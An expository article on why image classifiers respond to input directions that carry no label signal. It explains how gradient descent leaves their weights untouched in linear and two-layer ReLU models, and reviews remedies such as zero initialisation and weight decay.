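# Input directions without signal: irrelevant frequencies, spurious features and the robustness of classifiers

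## What is an input direction without signal?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "seven". Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until its labels match those that people gave a set of training images. Researchers usually measure a classifier's success by its accuracy on a separate set of test images. A classifier can score well and still respond to parts of the input that carry no information about the label. In the training images, those parts either never change or change independently of the label, so the training loss (the error that training reduces) barely depends on the weights there. If sensor noise or an attacker later changes those parts, the output can change too. Researchers have proposed this mechanism as one reason why image classifiers are fragile, but they disagree about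 how much of the fragility it explains.

### Pixels and frequencies

An image with $d$ pixel values is a vector $x$ in a $d$-dimensional space. Research in this field often uses two small datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, so $d = 784$. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 pixels square with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score.

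An input direction is a fixed pattern that can be added to an image, represented by a vector $u$ of length 1. The image's value along this direction is the inner product $\langle u, x\rangle$, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the pattern and the image. A direction can be a single pixel, a faint checkerboard over the whole image, or any other weighted mix of pixels.

Take an image of only two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Instead of giving the brightness of each, one can give

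$$a = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Up to constant factors, $a$ is the average of the two pixels and $b$ is their difference. We can recover the pixels from $a$ and $b$, since $x_1 = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (a-b)/\sqrt2$. The average is a low frequency because its pattern is the same at both pixels, while the difference is a high frequency because its pattern flips sign from one pixel to the next.

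The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does the same for a row of any length. In the form given by Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, it turns pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{d-1}$ into coefficients

$$\tilde x_k = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_k}{d}} \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} x_j \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(j + \tfrac12\right)k\right],$$

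with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_k = 2$ for every other $k$. Each coefficient measures how much of one cosine pattern the row contains, and a larger $k$ means a faster oscillation. For $d = 2$ the formula gives exactly $a$ and $b$. For a two-dimensional image one transforms the rows and then the columns.

If $C$ is the matrix of these cosines, then $\tilde x = Cx$. The matrix is orthogonal, so it turns the axes of the space without stretching anything, and its transpose is its inverse. A linear model outputs a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$ of the pixels. Transforming its weights in the same way, to $\tilde w = Cw$, gives the same output in frequencies, $\langle \tilde w, \tilde x\rangle$. The weight on each frequency is therefore a particular linear combination of the pixel weights.

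### Energy, variance and nearly empty directions

The energy of an image is the sum of its squared values. An orthogonal transform preserves it (Parseval's theorem), so we can divide the energy among frequencies. Two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.5 have energy 0.61, of which 0.605 belongs to the average and 0.005 to the difference.

That uneven split is typical of photographs. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured the logarithm of light intensity in about 4,000 photographs. A single pixel had a standard deviation of 0.79. The difference between two horizontal neighbours had a standard deviation of 0.26, and its histogram had a sharp peak at zero. The average therefore holds about 97% of the variance of a two-pixel image, and the difference about 3%. In whole images, energy also falls as frequency rises. Ma and colleagues cite earlier measurements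 in which energy is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, and *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows the decline for CIFAR-10.

The variance along a direction $u$ measures how much $\langle u, x\rangle$ differs from image to image. It is given by $\mathrm{Var}\langle u, x\rangle = u^\top \Sigma u$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Variance is not quite the same as energy. For example, a pixel that is white in every image has high energy but no variance, so it cannot help to tell one image from another.

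The first principal component of a set of images is the direction along which the images vary most, and each further component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. If the statistics of images do not depend on the position in the frame, sinusoidal waves are a valid set of principal components, as Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) explain in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*. The variance along each wave is the power at that frequency, so the directions with little variance in photographs are mostly high frequencies.

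There are a lot of them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted how many principal components it takes to cover most of the variance:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Components for 90% | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |

In CIFAR-10, 7% of the dimensions hold 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 hold the remaining 5%. Those 2,856 dimensions still have some variance, but much of the theory in this area assumes directions that have none. Such directions also exist, often because someone created them. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) padded the MNIST digits with zeros to 32 by 32 pixels, which adds 240 pixels that are identical in every image. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative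 features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps only a 16 by 16 block of low frequencies, so three quarters of all frequencies are zero in every training image.

### Perturbations, risk and margin

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to an image. Its size depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Raising one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in both norms. Raising all 3,072 values by 0.1 leaves the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 0.1 but brings the $\ell_2$ norm to about 5.5. Going from pixels to frequencies preserves the $\ell_2$ norm but in general changes the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the $\ell_2$ norm is more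 convenient for arguments about frequencies.

An adversarial perturbation is a small one chosen to alter the model's output. To say how much damage such perturbations can do, one compares two averages of the loss $\ell$ over inputs $X$ with labels $Y$:

$$R_s(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right], \qquad R_a(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(X+\delta), Y)\right].$$

$R_s$ is the standard risk, the expected loss on unaltered inputs. $R_a$ is the adversarial risk, the expected loss under the worst perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. A common $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10, which Prach and Lampert also use, is $\epsilon = 36/255$ on a brightness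 scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than 1/255, which is one brightness step in the image file.

Risk describes a classifier as a whole. The margin shows where it is sensitive. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define it as the length of the smallest perturbation, within a chosen set of directions, that changes the predicted class. Suppose a linear classifier decides between two classes by the sign of $s(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + c$. Moving the image by a distance $t$ along $u$ changes the score by $t\langle w, u\rangle$, so the margin along $u$ is

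$$\frac{|s(x)|}{|\langle w, u\rangle|}.$$

A large weight along $u$ means a small margin. If the weight is zero, no perturbation along $u$ of any size changes the class, which is the behavior we want when $u$ carries no signal. Test accuracy cannot show whether a classifier has this property, because if every test image has the value zero along $u$, two classifiers that differ only in their weight on $u$ classify every test image identically.

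### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A direction is signal-free if the image's value along it carries no information about the label, even to someone who knows the rest of the image. If two pixels are each black or white at random and the label records whether they match, either pixel alone gives no information about the label. But someone who knows one pixel can work out the label from the other, so neither is signal-free.

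An input direction without signal is either a zero-variance direction, along which the training inputs do not vary, or a nuisance direction, along which they vary independently of the label. Papers also call zero-variance directions off-subspace or off-manifold. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) created nuisance directions by surrounding MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with a frame of random noise. In a finite training set, some of that noise will correlate with the labels by chance, and a model that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, may use those correlations.

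Shortcuts and non-robust features carry signal. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier is used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the standard example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. An ordinary test set does not expose the problem, because the cows in it stand on grass too.

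A non-robust feature predicts the label on both training data and ordinary test data, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. The term comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $g$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the label as $y = \pm 1$. A feature is useful if the average $\mathbb{E}[y\, g(x)]$ is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if this average becomes negative when an adversary can perturb each $x$.

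| Case | Example | Does the input vary along it? | Does it predict the training label? | Does it predict the label in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance direction | A border pixel that is black in every training image | No | No | No |
| Nuisance direction | Random noise framing the picture | Yes | Only by coincidence | No |
| Shortcut | Grass around a cow | Yes | Yes | No, if cows also appear elsewhere |
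| Non-robust feature | A faint fine-grained pattern in a photograph | Yes, often very little | Yes | Yes, until someone perturbs it |

The table includes both directions and features, which is hard to avoid. Every direction $u$ gives a feature, the value $\langle u, x\rangle$, but whether a picture contains grass is a complicated function of many pixels that no single direction captures.

The literature uses "spurious feature" for two of these cases. Bombari and Mondelli use it for features that are independent of the label, which are better called irrelevant features. Most other authors mean shortcuts. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 44% objected to correlations that do not generalise to new data and 36% to correlations that are not relevant to the task, with some papers doing both. Only about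 4% relied on the definition from statistics, a correlation without a causal link. One definition they quote describes spurious features as "predictive of the target in the train data", but the noise frame is predictive only by accident. A theorem about one kind of spurious feature may therefore not apply to an experiment on the other.

### Low variance does not mean no signal

The principal component counts are not counts of signal-free directions. Prach and Lampert projected the CIFAR-10 images onto different groups of principal components, then trained and tested an ordinary network on each version. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

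| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| All | 100% | 94% |

The 2,560 components with the least variance, which together hold 2% of it, are nearly enough to classify the images, while the 16 with the most variance are a poor basis for classification. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found the same pattern on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy was 45% with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold 20%. The pattern seems to depend on the kind of image. In their data, the high-variance components worked well for classifying pictures without a background, and *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in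 the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) reports that the signal for handwriting is also in the high-variance components.

Low variance makes a signal easy to destroy. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation along $u$. The scaled feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is the value along $u$ minus its mean, divided by $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be its correlation with the label. An adversary who moves every image a distance $\epsilon$ forwards or backwards along $u$, whichever is worse for its label, lowers the correlation to $\rho - \epsilon/\sigma$, which is negative when $\epsilon > \rho\sigma$. In the photographs of Huang and Mumford, the standard deviation along the two-pixel average is about six times that along the difference. If both predicted some label equally well, reversing the average's correlation with the label would take a perturbation about six times as large as reversing the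 difference's.

Ma and colleagues call frequencies irrelevant if removing them from the training images lowers accuracy on the original test images only slightly. Such frequencies can still carry signal. In the CIFAR-10 results above, dropping components 513 to 3,072 lowers accuracy by three percentage points, although those components alone give 85% accuracy. Much of their information about the label is also present in the first 512.

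## Why does training leave the weights on such directions undetermined?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the loss depends on it. If every training image is zero along some direction, the loss does not depend on the weight there, and training leaves that weight at its initial value. Ma and colleagues derive this for linear regression, where one can solve every step exactly.

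### The loss is flat along a zero-variance direction

Ma and colleagues replace photographs with synthetic inputs. The value $x_i$ at frequency $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, independently of the other frequencies. The model predicts a number, $\langle w, x\rangle$, and the correct answer is $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector of true weights and there is no noise. The irrelevant frequencies are those with variance zero, which is a stricter definition than the one they use for photographs, where irrelevant frequencies can have some variance and some signal.

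The loss is half the squared error. Write $e = w - w^*$ for the error in the weights. Because the frequencies are independent and have mean zero, the cross terms drop out of the standard risk:

$$R_s(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle e, X\rangle^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_i \sigma_i^2 e_i^2.$$

The gradient is $\Sigma e$, the input covariance times the weight error, and its entry for frequency $i$ is $\sigma_i^2 e_i$. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate $\eta$, so after $t$ steps

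$$e_i(t) = (1 - \eta\sigma_i^2)^t\, e_i(0).$$

If $\sigma_i^2$ is positive and the learning rate is small enough, the error shrinks towards zero. If $\sigma_i^2 = 0$, the factor is 1, so the weight never changes.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues used three frequencies with variances 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, and a learning rate of 0.01. By the formula, the error at the first frequency halves about every 6,900 steps, the error at the second halves about every 27,700 steps, and the error at the third never shrinks. A direction with very little variance therefore behaves like a zero-variance direction for a long time. This matters for photographs because they have many such directions.

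Any weight vector that matches $w^*$ on the relevant frequencies has zero standard risk, whatever its other weights are. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model only has to learn to use the relevant information correctly, while its use of irrelevant information is "under-constrained and can lead to solutions sensitive to perturbations". This is a special case of underspecification, where many models fit the training data equally well but differ in their predictions elsewhere. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the degree of underspecification indicates how strongly arbitrary and random factors influence the outcome of training. Here the random factor is the initial weights.

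### Leftover weights raise the adversarial risk

Take a model with zero standard risk and add a perturbation $\delta$ to its input. The correct answer stays the same, but the output moves by $\langle w, \delta\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can move it by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and it achieves this when it points along $w$ itself. The adversarial risk is therefore

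$$R_a(w) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\Big(\sum_{\text{relevant}} (w_i^*)^2 + \sum_{\text{irrelevant}} w_i(0)^2\Big),$$

where the second form is for a model that gradient descent has trained to convergence. The first sum is the same for every model with zero standard risk. The second comes from the initial weights, and it is zero only if the model ignores the irrelevant frequencies altogether.

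The weight norm also matters for models that make errors. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the worst squared error on an input is $(|y - \langle w, x\rangle| + \epsilon\|w\|_2)^2$. With risk measured by the squared error, without the factor of one half, the adversarial risk lies between the sum of the standard risk and $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ and twice that sum.

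### Example: two pixels that are always equal

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness $b$ in every image, and the correct answer is $b$. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. For example, weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ give $0.5b + 0.5b = b$, and weights of $(10, -9)$ give $10b - 9b = b$.

The norms of these two weight vectors are 0.71 and 13.45. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore change the output by at most 0.07 in the first model and 1.35 in the second. The worst such perturbation for the second model raises the first pixel by 0.074 and lowers the other by 0.067. If both pixels start at 0.6, the output rises from 0.6 to about 1.95. The adversarial risk of the second model is 362 times that of the first.

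In terms of frequencies, both models put a weight of 0.71 on the average of the two pixels. The first model puts a weight of 0 on their difference, which is zero in every image, and the second puts a weight of 13.4 on it. Neither pixel is constant, and each alone predicts the answer perfectly. As Ma and colleagues point out, an irrelevant frequency makes the pixels redundant, so one can work out some of them from the others. For example, in a row of three pixels without the highest frequency, the middle pixel is always the mean of its neighbours. One can add any multiple of the pattern $(1, -2, 1)$ to the weights without changing any prediction.

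The loss permits $(10, -9)$, but gradient descent would have to start somewhere like $(9.5, -9.5)$ to end there, and nobody initialises a model that way. Both pixels have the same value, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. Starting from $(0.3, -0.1)$, training ends at $(0.7, 0.3)$, which is almost as robust as $(0.5, 0.5)$. How bad the leftover weights are in practice depends on their size and number.

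### Example: a thousand small weights

Suppose a model has one useful weight of 1 and 1,000 irrelevant weights, which training leaves at random initial values with mean 0 and variance 0.01. A typical irrelevant weight is only a tenth the size of the useful one, but together they raise the expected squared norm from 1 to $1 + 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 11$. The norm therefore rises from 1 to about 3.3, and the adversarial risk is 11 times as high. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the useful input by $0.3\epsilon$ and each irrelevant input by only about $0.03\epsilon$, but the irrelevant inputs together account for $3.0\epsilon$ of the $3.3\epsilon$ change in the output.

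In general, the leftover weights add their number times their variance to the squared norm. Ma and colleagues note that this can be large when most of the $d$ frequencies are irrelevant, but they hold the variance fixed as $d$ grows. Common ways of initialising a network reduce it. For example, LeCun initialisation, described in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024), sets the variance of each layer's weights to one divided by the layer's number of inputs. The leftover weights then add at most about 1 to the expected squared norm, however many irrelevant inputs there are. In the example, the variance would be about 0.001 and the norm about 1.4. So a large number of irrelevant directions does not by itself make a linear model fragile.

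Now replace the worst perturbation with a random one of the same length. The squared inner product of $w$ with a random direction is on average $\|w\|_2^2/d$, so the output typically moves by $\epsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$. With 1,001 inputs, that is about 32 times less than the worst case:

| Variance of the leftover weights | Weight norm | Effect of the worst perturbation | Typical effect of a random perturbation |
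|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.0\epsilon$ | $0.03\epsilon$ |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | $1.4\epsilon$ | $0.04\epsilon$ |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | $3.3\epsilon$ | $0.10\epsilon$ |

A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ hardly affects even the most fragile of these models, so a test with a little random noise can miss the problem. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by the same factor of about $\sqrt d$. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this to an adversary who can search only a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The shortest adversarial perturbation in that subspace is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full space, so an adversary who searches a random 1% of the dimensions can find one that is only about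 ten times as long.

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. An adversarial perturbation of the usual length, 36/255, changes each value by less than one brightness step if it is spread evenly. Random noise with the same effect on a linear model has a standard deviation of 36 steps, which is plainly visible as grain.

Random noise distinguishes the fragile model from the robust one better when it is confined to the 1,000 irrelevant directions. It then typically moves the fragile model's output by $0.1\epsilon$ and does not move the robust model's output at all. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this kind of evaluation a stress test, meaning one that uses inputs designed to check a particular expectation about the model. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, checks fewer such expectations.

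### Starting at zero

The simplest remedy in a linear model is to set all initial weights to zero. Gradient descent then leaves the irrelevant weights at zero, their most robust value.

In a linear model, each training example adds a multiple of its input to the gradient. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if the weights $w$ start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any vector $v$ perpendicular to all the training inputs is also perpendicular to this sum, so $\langle w, v\rangle = 0$ and perturbations along $v$ do not change the model's output. This holds even if no one knows which directions are irrelevant.

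Suppose gradient descent from zero finds weights $w$ that fit the training data exactly. Any other exact fit has the form $w + v$, with $v$ perpendicular to all the training inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared norm is $\|w\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2$, which is larger than $\|w\|_2^2$ unless $v$ is zero. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

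Petersen and Zech show that from any other starting point, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs. This is the solution closest to the starting point. *Direction Matters* (2020) remarks that the literature speaks of a bias towards the minimum norm only because people usually start at zero. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that the perpendicular part stays fixed for a broad range of losses, not just the squared error, because the updates are still sums of training inputs. This argument fails for sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient.

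When the training set is limited, some directions are perpendicular to every training image even though other images vary along them. A thousand CIFAR-10 images span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,072 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. Weights that start at zero stay at zero along these directions, some of which may carry signal. Missing that signal lowers accuracy on new images, so an ordinary test can detect the problem.

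Training directly for robustness also gives the minimum-norm solution, at least when the perturbations are small. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation of each training input. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, in a linear model with more weights than training examples, the minimum-norm solution minimises this loss for every perturbation size up to a threshold. Beyond the threshold, weights that don't fit the training data exactly achieve a lower loss.

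This remedy does not work for networks with hidden layers. If all their weights start at zero, the weights' gradients are also zero and the weights never change, so people start them at random values.

### Penalising large weights

Another remedy is to add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss, which statisticians call ridge regression. At the new minimum, the weight on frequency $i$ is

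$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda}\, w_i^*.$$

The penalty drives the irrelevant weights to zero from any starting point, because each step multiplies them by $1 - \eta\lambda$. But it also shrinks the useful weights, most of all where the variance is low. In the three-frequency experiment of Ma and colleagues, the true weights on the two relevant frequencies are 5 and 10, and their variances are 0.01 and 0.0025. A penalty with $\lambda = 0.001$ would reduce the weights to 4.5 and 7.1, so the model would no longer predict correctly even on unaltered inputs. Prach and Lampert found that the low-variance components of CIFAR-10 carry a lot of signal, so this shrinkage is a real drawback for photographs.

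A smaller penalty distorts the useful weights less but takes longer to shrink the irrelevant ones. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ the useful weights would be 4.95 and 9.6, but at a learning rate of 0.01 the irrelevant weights would take about 690,000 steps to halve, compared with 69,000 for the larger penalty. Petersen and Zech prove that the penalised solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Starting the weights at zero leads to the minimum-norm solution without having to wait for irrelevant weights to decay.

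### What the linear model assumes away

The derivation assumes that the inputs have mean zero. If a border pixel is instead white, with value 1, in every training image, it has no variance, but its weight still adds a constant to the output, just like the constant term $c$ that linear models usually include. The data determine only the sum of this weight and $c$. If both start at zero, they receive identical updates, and each ends up at half the required constant. The model is then sensitive to a pixel that carries no signal, even though training started at zero and found the minimum-norm solution. Subtracting the average image from the data before training prevents this.

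The correct answers also contain no noise, and with noisy answers the minimum norm can be large. Ribeiro and Schön derive the expected squared norm of the minimum-norm solution when the answers contain noise of variance $\tau^2$. For $n$ training examples, each direction along which the inputs vary adds $\tau^2/(n s_i^2)$, where $s_i^2$ is their variance along it. If $n$ is 1,000 and $\tau^2$ is 1, a direction with variance 0.01 adds 0.1 and a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 10. A direction with zero variance adds nothing. So if training runs long enough to fit the noise, directions along which the inputs barely vary, including nuisance directions, can do more harm than directions along which they don't vary at all.

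The same problem can be much worse in more flexible models. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies a type of regression that approximates very wide networks and proves that overfitting can make the adversarial risk of its minimum-norm solution grow without limit. The minimum-norm solution is therefore not robust in general, even though it is the most robust exact fit to noiseless data in the linear model.

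The result also depends on measuring perturbations by their $\ell_2$ length. If the adversary can instead change every input by up to $\epsilon$, the output moves by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum can be large even when the $\ell_2$ norm is small. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with $m$ inputs that each contain a faint copy of the correct answer plus noise. The best model gives each input a weight of $1/\sqrt m$. Its standard risk is $1/m$ and its weight vector has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, but the absolute weights add up to $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 inputs, changing each by 0.01 can move the output by 1, which is as large as the standard deviation of the answer itself. Every input in this example is useful, so a model can be fragile without putting any weight on irrelevant directions.

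Finally, a classifier's scores do not have to match fixed target values. If a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly and is trained with the logistic loss, larger scores always reduce the loss a little further. The useful weights therefore keep growing while the leftover weights stay fixed. This widens the margin along an irrelevant direction as training continues, so the harm from the leftover weights depends on when training stops.

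## Does the same thing happen in neural networks?

Melamed and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer. If all training inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value, just like the irrelevant weights in the linear model. The trained network therefore responds to perturbations in directions in which the training inputs don't vary. It is less clear how far this applies to the networks people use for photographs, because the proof relies on assumptions that those networks and photographs don't satisfy.

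### Why part of the first layer never changes

The network takes an input $x$ with $d$ values and computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron. The function $\sigma$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron contributes to the output only if $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ is positive, in which case we call it active on $x$. The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and each $u_i$ is either $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, chosen at random. Gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the first-layer weights $w_i$, while the output weights $u_i$ stay fixed.

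The training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d - \ell$, so they have zero variance in the $\ell$ directions perpendicular to $P$. For one training input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a scalar multiple of $x$ if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. As in the linear model, every update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, never changes.

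In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) prove the same for the first layer of ReLU networks of any depth. To illustrate this, they trained an MNIST classifier to 98.14% test accuracy, then altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the digits vary least. The output for a digit changed only when they also moved the digit along that direction.

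### How steep the network is off the subspace

The gradient of the output with respect to the input shows how fast the output changes as the input moves. At a point $x_0$ in $P$, the part of this gradient perpendicular to $P$ is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the $k$ neurons that are active on $x_0$. Training never uses the leftover weights $\hat w_i$, so they remain independent random numbers, and they have no influence on which neurons are active on $x_0$. Each of the $\ell$ entries of the sum has variance $k/(md)$, so the expected squared length is $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues guarantees at least half of that:

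$$\left\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the part perpendicular to $P$. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random initial weights. Here $k/m$ is the fraction of neurons that are active, and $\ell/d$ is the fraction of directions that are empty.

Suppose half the neurons are active. If we project MNIST onto 32 dimensions, 752 of its 784 directions are empty, so the bound is 0.49 and the typical slope is 0.69. With the 240 constant pixels that Prach and Lampert added to MNIST, $d$ is 1,024 and $\ell$ is 240, so the bound is 0.24 and the typical slope is 0.34.

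In the linear model, leftover weights with this initial variance add at most about 1 to the expected squared norm, and the same limit applies here. But a slope of 0.69 can still be much larger than the network needs to separate the classes. If the pixel values are around 1 in size, an input has a length of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. If two inputs from different classes are 28 apart and have outputs of 1 and −1, the average slope between them is only 0.07, about a tenth of the network's slope in directions that carry no signal.

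This comparison depends on the scale of the inputs. If all pixel values were a tenth as large, the two inputs would be 2.8 apart and the network would need a slope of 0.71 to separate them. The leftover slope would still be 0.69, but it would no longer be large compared with the slope the network needs.

### One perturbation direction for every input

A steep slope at one point does not prove that an adversarial perturbation exists, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation explicitly. For an input with a positive output, it is

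$$z = \alpha\Big(\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i - \sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the length. For an input with a negative output, the sign of $z$ is reversed.

Adding $z$ changes the input of neuron $i$ by $\langle \hat w_i, z\rangle$. The neuron's own leftover weights contribute about $\alpha\ell/d$ in magnitude to this change, with the opposite sign to $u_i$. The leftover weights of the other neurons contribute a random amount of about $\alpha\sqrt{m\ell}/d$. If $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the neuron's own contribution is larger, so the perturbation raises the input of every neuron that lowers the output and lowers the input of every neuron that raises it. Neither change can raise the output, whether or not the neuron is active.

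The direction of $z$ depends only on the random initial weights and the signs of the $u_i$, so the same direction works for every input in $P$. Only the required length differs:

$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weight favours the other class. The factor $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ appears because the slope off the subspace is proportional to $\sqrt{\ell/d}$, and the distance to the boundary is roughly the output divided by the slope. If half of all directions are empty, the factor is 1.4. If 1% are empty, it is 10. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) derives a similar rate under different assumptions.

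The constants in the bound are very loose. For MNIST in 32 dimensions, with a quarter of the neurons active and favouring the other class, the bound is 46 times the output, while the initial slope along $z$ suggests a length of only about twice the output. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) supports estimating the length from the slope, because it proves that two-layer networks in the same setting are almost linear along directions perpendicular to the data, over the distances that adversarial perturbations cover.

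The theorem also requires many more empty directions than neurons, with $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. This allows only 3 neurons for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, while real networks have hundreds or thousands. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The bound on the gradient does not need it, so the steep slope is better supported than the universal direction.

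### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

The leftover weights are the only source of the off-subspace slope, so shrinking them should make the network more robust. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, then with high probability the slope is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. The standard choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$, which is about 40 times smaller for MNIST, the slope is at most $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036. At that slope, a perturbation must have length 28 to change the output by 1, which is about the length of the input if its pixel values are around 1.

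The other remedy is weight decay, the penalty on large weights from the linear model. It again multiplies the leftover weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, so after $T$ steps the slope is at most

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

Weight decay therefore has the same effect on the off-subspace slope as starting with smaller weights. With a learning rate of 0.02 and $\lambda = 0.005$, weight decay takes about 37,000 steps to shrink the leftover weights by a factor of 40.

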